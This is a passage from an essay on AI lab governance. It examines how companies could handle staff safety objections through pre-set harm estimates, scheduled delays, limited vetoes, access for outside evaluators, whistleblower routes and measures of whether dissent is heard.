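The calculation so far assumes that everyone agrees a missed danger does 50 units of harm. Suppose everyone accepts that 3% of objections are sound, but an executive puts the harm at 20 units and an evaluator puts it at 1,000. He will think pauses are worthwhile only if more than 5% of objections are sound, while she will think 0.1% is enough. He will see a series of expensive false alarms, and she will see reckless launches. Better records of past objections won't settle the argument, because the two already agree on how often objections are sound.

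Staff at AI companies disagree about the dangers, and a company can't wait for them to agree. When no launch is near, its board could decide how much harm to assume for each kind of danger and write it down. The figures might be wrong, but neither side of a dispute could adjust them to suit a particular decision.

The company could also build in a delay that nobody has to request. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He also said the company had postponed the initial training of its next model until at least January to address safety and security concerns, although no incident had prompted the decision.

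A scheduled wait means no individual has to take the blame for a delay, and an objection that the team can resolve within the 14 days doesn't make the wait longer. But the company has to wait even when nobody has a concern. Anthropic's version also covers only one use of a new model, so it wouldn't by itself give an evaluator more time before a public release.

### Should one person be able to stop a launch?

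Unlike a right to delay, a right to stop has no end date. It is best justified when the harm could not be undone, as when a company publishes a dangerous model's weights. A company that gives evaluators only a few days may release a model before they can finish the most important test.

The risk of a mistaken veto grows with the number of people who hold one. Suppose 20 evaluators each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a safe model is too dangerous to release. The chance that at least one blocks it is 64%. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this kind of problem the "unilateralist's curse". If two evaluators must agree to block a release, the chance of a mistaken veto falls to 26%, but a lone evaluator who is right can no longer stop the launch.

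A reasonable compromise is to let any evaluator briefly delay a release, and let a body such as OpenAI's board committee, which can already halt releases, extend the delay indefinitely. The evaluator must be able to present her evidence to that body herself.

### Who may see the evidence?

A dissenter needs to see the evidence and discuss it with people who understand it, but good security limits access to a few people. Suppose each ordinary reader of a safety case has a 2% chance of noticing a serious flaw, each specialist has a 20% chance, and every reader has a 0.5% chance of leaking the document. If readers act independently, the effect of widening access depends greatly on who gets it.

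| Readers | Chance that someone notices the flaw | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ordinary readers | 18% | 5% |
| 200 ordinary readers | 98% | 63% |
| 10 ordinary readers and 10 specialists | 91% | 10% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a few well-chosen outsiders may be worth more than a company-wide mailing.

Companies have serious reasons for secrecy. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Transformer notes that executives also fear staff will release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing.

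But the information a company considers a trade secret may be the very information someone needs to judge a model's risk. A person familiar with past evaluations made this point in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* and said it leads to arguments over redactions. Secrecy rules also don't stop people from talking. After Coxon's resignation, many AI workers talked in encrypted chats and at private dinners as well as in office channels, The Irish Times reports. A company that forbids too much may push discussion to places where it can't protect its secrets or hear concerns. Unclear rules can also frighten staff into silence, as the disputed dismissals at OpenAI suggest.

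Outside reviewers with permission to see confidential material could help with both problems. An evaluator could ask one of them about the score of nine without leaking anything. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests on a finished model couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to do embedded evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is sound.

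METR has about six people inside Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the access but objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". METR's team may still have time to hear a few worried employees, if Anthropic tells staff that this is part of the team's job.

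Two people familiar with the talks between the companies and the reviewers told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic replied that reviewers it already knows decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but lets reviewers disclose whether it made major redactions. The two sides have also discussed having company employees watch the reviewers work. This might prevent theft, but an evaluator at the company is unlikely to criticise her manager's summary to the reviewers while a colleague is listening.

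Reviewers also need to be independent. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators used an open letter to object to reviewers having other significant business with the companies they assess. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed a legal system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies can't pick the most lenient. This proposal resembles the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat.

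American intelligence agencies have an older procedure for dissent about secrets. Under a 1998 law, staff can take an urgent concern to an inspector general who has clearance to hear it. The inspector general has 14 days to judge whether it is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, and Congress learned of it because the inspector general wrote to the committees. An outside reviewer at an AI company would likewise need to be able to reach the board without management's permission.

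### How could anyone tell whether the system works?

A company could track at least six measures, but each of them can mislead, and managers could manipulate each one.

| Measure | How it can mislead | How managers could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of objections | A rise may mean more trust or more danger | Encourage trivial objections |
| Time to answer | A fast answer may be careless | Send a short reply and close the case |
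| Share that changed a decision | It leaves out problems that people fixed informally | Count small edits as changes |
| Later careers of objectors | There are too few objectors to compare | Promote them to jobs without influence |
| Anonymous surveys | People who have quit don't answer | Hint that a bad result will hurt the team |
| Planted test cases | Planted problems may be easier to spot than real ones | Warn staff when to expect one |

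The share of objections that changed a decision can make a good system look useless, even though it seems like the most direct measure. Most pulls of Toyota's cord don't stop the line because a team leader solves the problem first. In Ontario, an employer who settles a worker's concern doesn't have to call an inspector, so the inspectors' decisions don't include that success.

The number of recorded refusals also depends on how they are classified. Ontario treats a work refusal that doesn't meet the legal requirements as a complaint. Canadian HR Reporter found that the province received 65 refusals and 1,937 complaints related to COVID-19 in April 2020. An AI company could similarly make its figures look better by recording awkward objections as "feedback".

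Having outsiders review a random sample of rejected objections would be more informative, much as engineers rechecked pollution readings in Gujarat. If they found that 4 of 20 had been sound, the company would know it was dismissing too many, even if it answered all of them within a week. SHRM reports similar advice that companies with stop-work authority should tell the whole workforce about each incident, what managers corrected and what they learned.

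It is harder to assess whether objecting affects people's careers. Suppose 15% of staff normally leave in a year and three of ten objectors leave. That is twice the usual rate, but at least three of ten would leave about 18% of the time even if objecting made no difference. The company would need to collect several years of data or pool its figures with those of other companies.

Anonymous surveys can reach people who never objected, but an evaluator on a team of five may not believe that her answer is anonymous. A method based on an idea Stanley Warner published in 1965 hides what each person's "yes" means. Each person privately tosses a coin before answering whether she has withheld a serious safety concern. She answers "yes" if it lands heads and answers honestly if it lands tails, so nobody else can tell whether a particular "yes" is true. If 60 of 100 people say yes, about 50 of those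 answers come from the coin. The other 10 come from the roughly 50 people who answered honestly, so about 20% of staff have withheld a concern. The method needs many people, because with 100 answers the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 39%.

Planted test cases are useful because the company already knows the right answer. It could slip a flawed test result into a practice review and see whether the problem reaches the leadership. Such tests can reveal failures that don't show up in ordinary records. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

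If a planted problem doesn't reach the decision-makers, somebody should ask the evaluators whether they missed it, kept quiet or told a manager who left it out. A few successes would prove little, because a system that passes along only 55% of problems has a 5% chance of passing along five in a row. The exercise can also do harm if staff start to dismiss real warnings as drills, so the company should tell staff that it runs such tests and confine the tests to practice reviews. A planted case still can't fully reproduce the pressure of a real launch, because reporting it doesn't make an evaluator's friends lose months of work.
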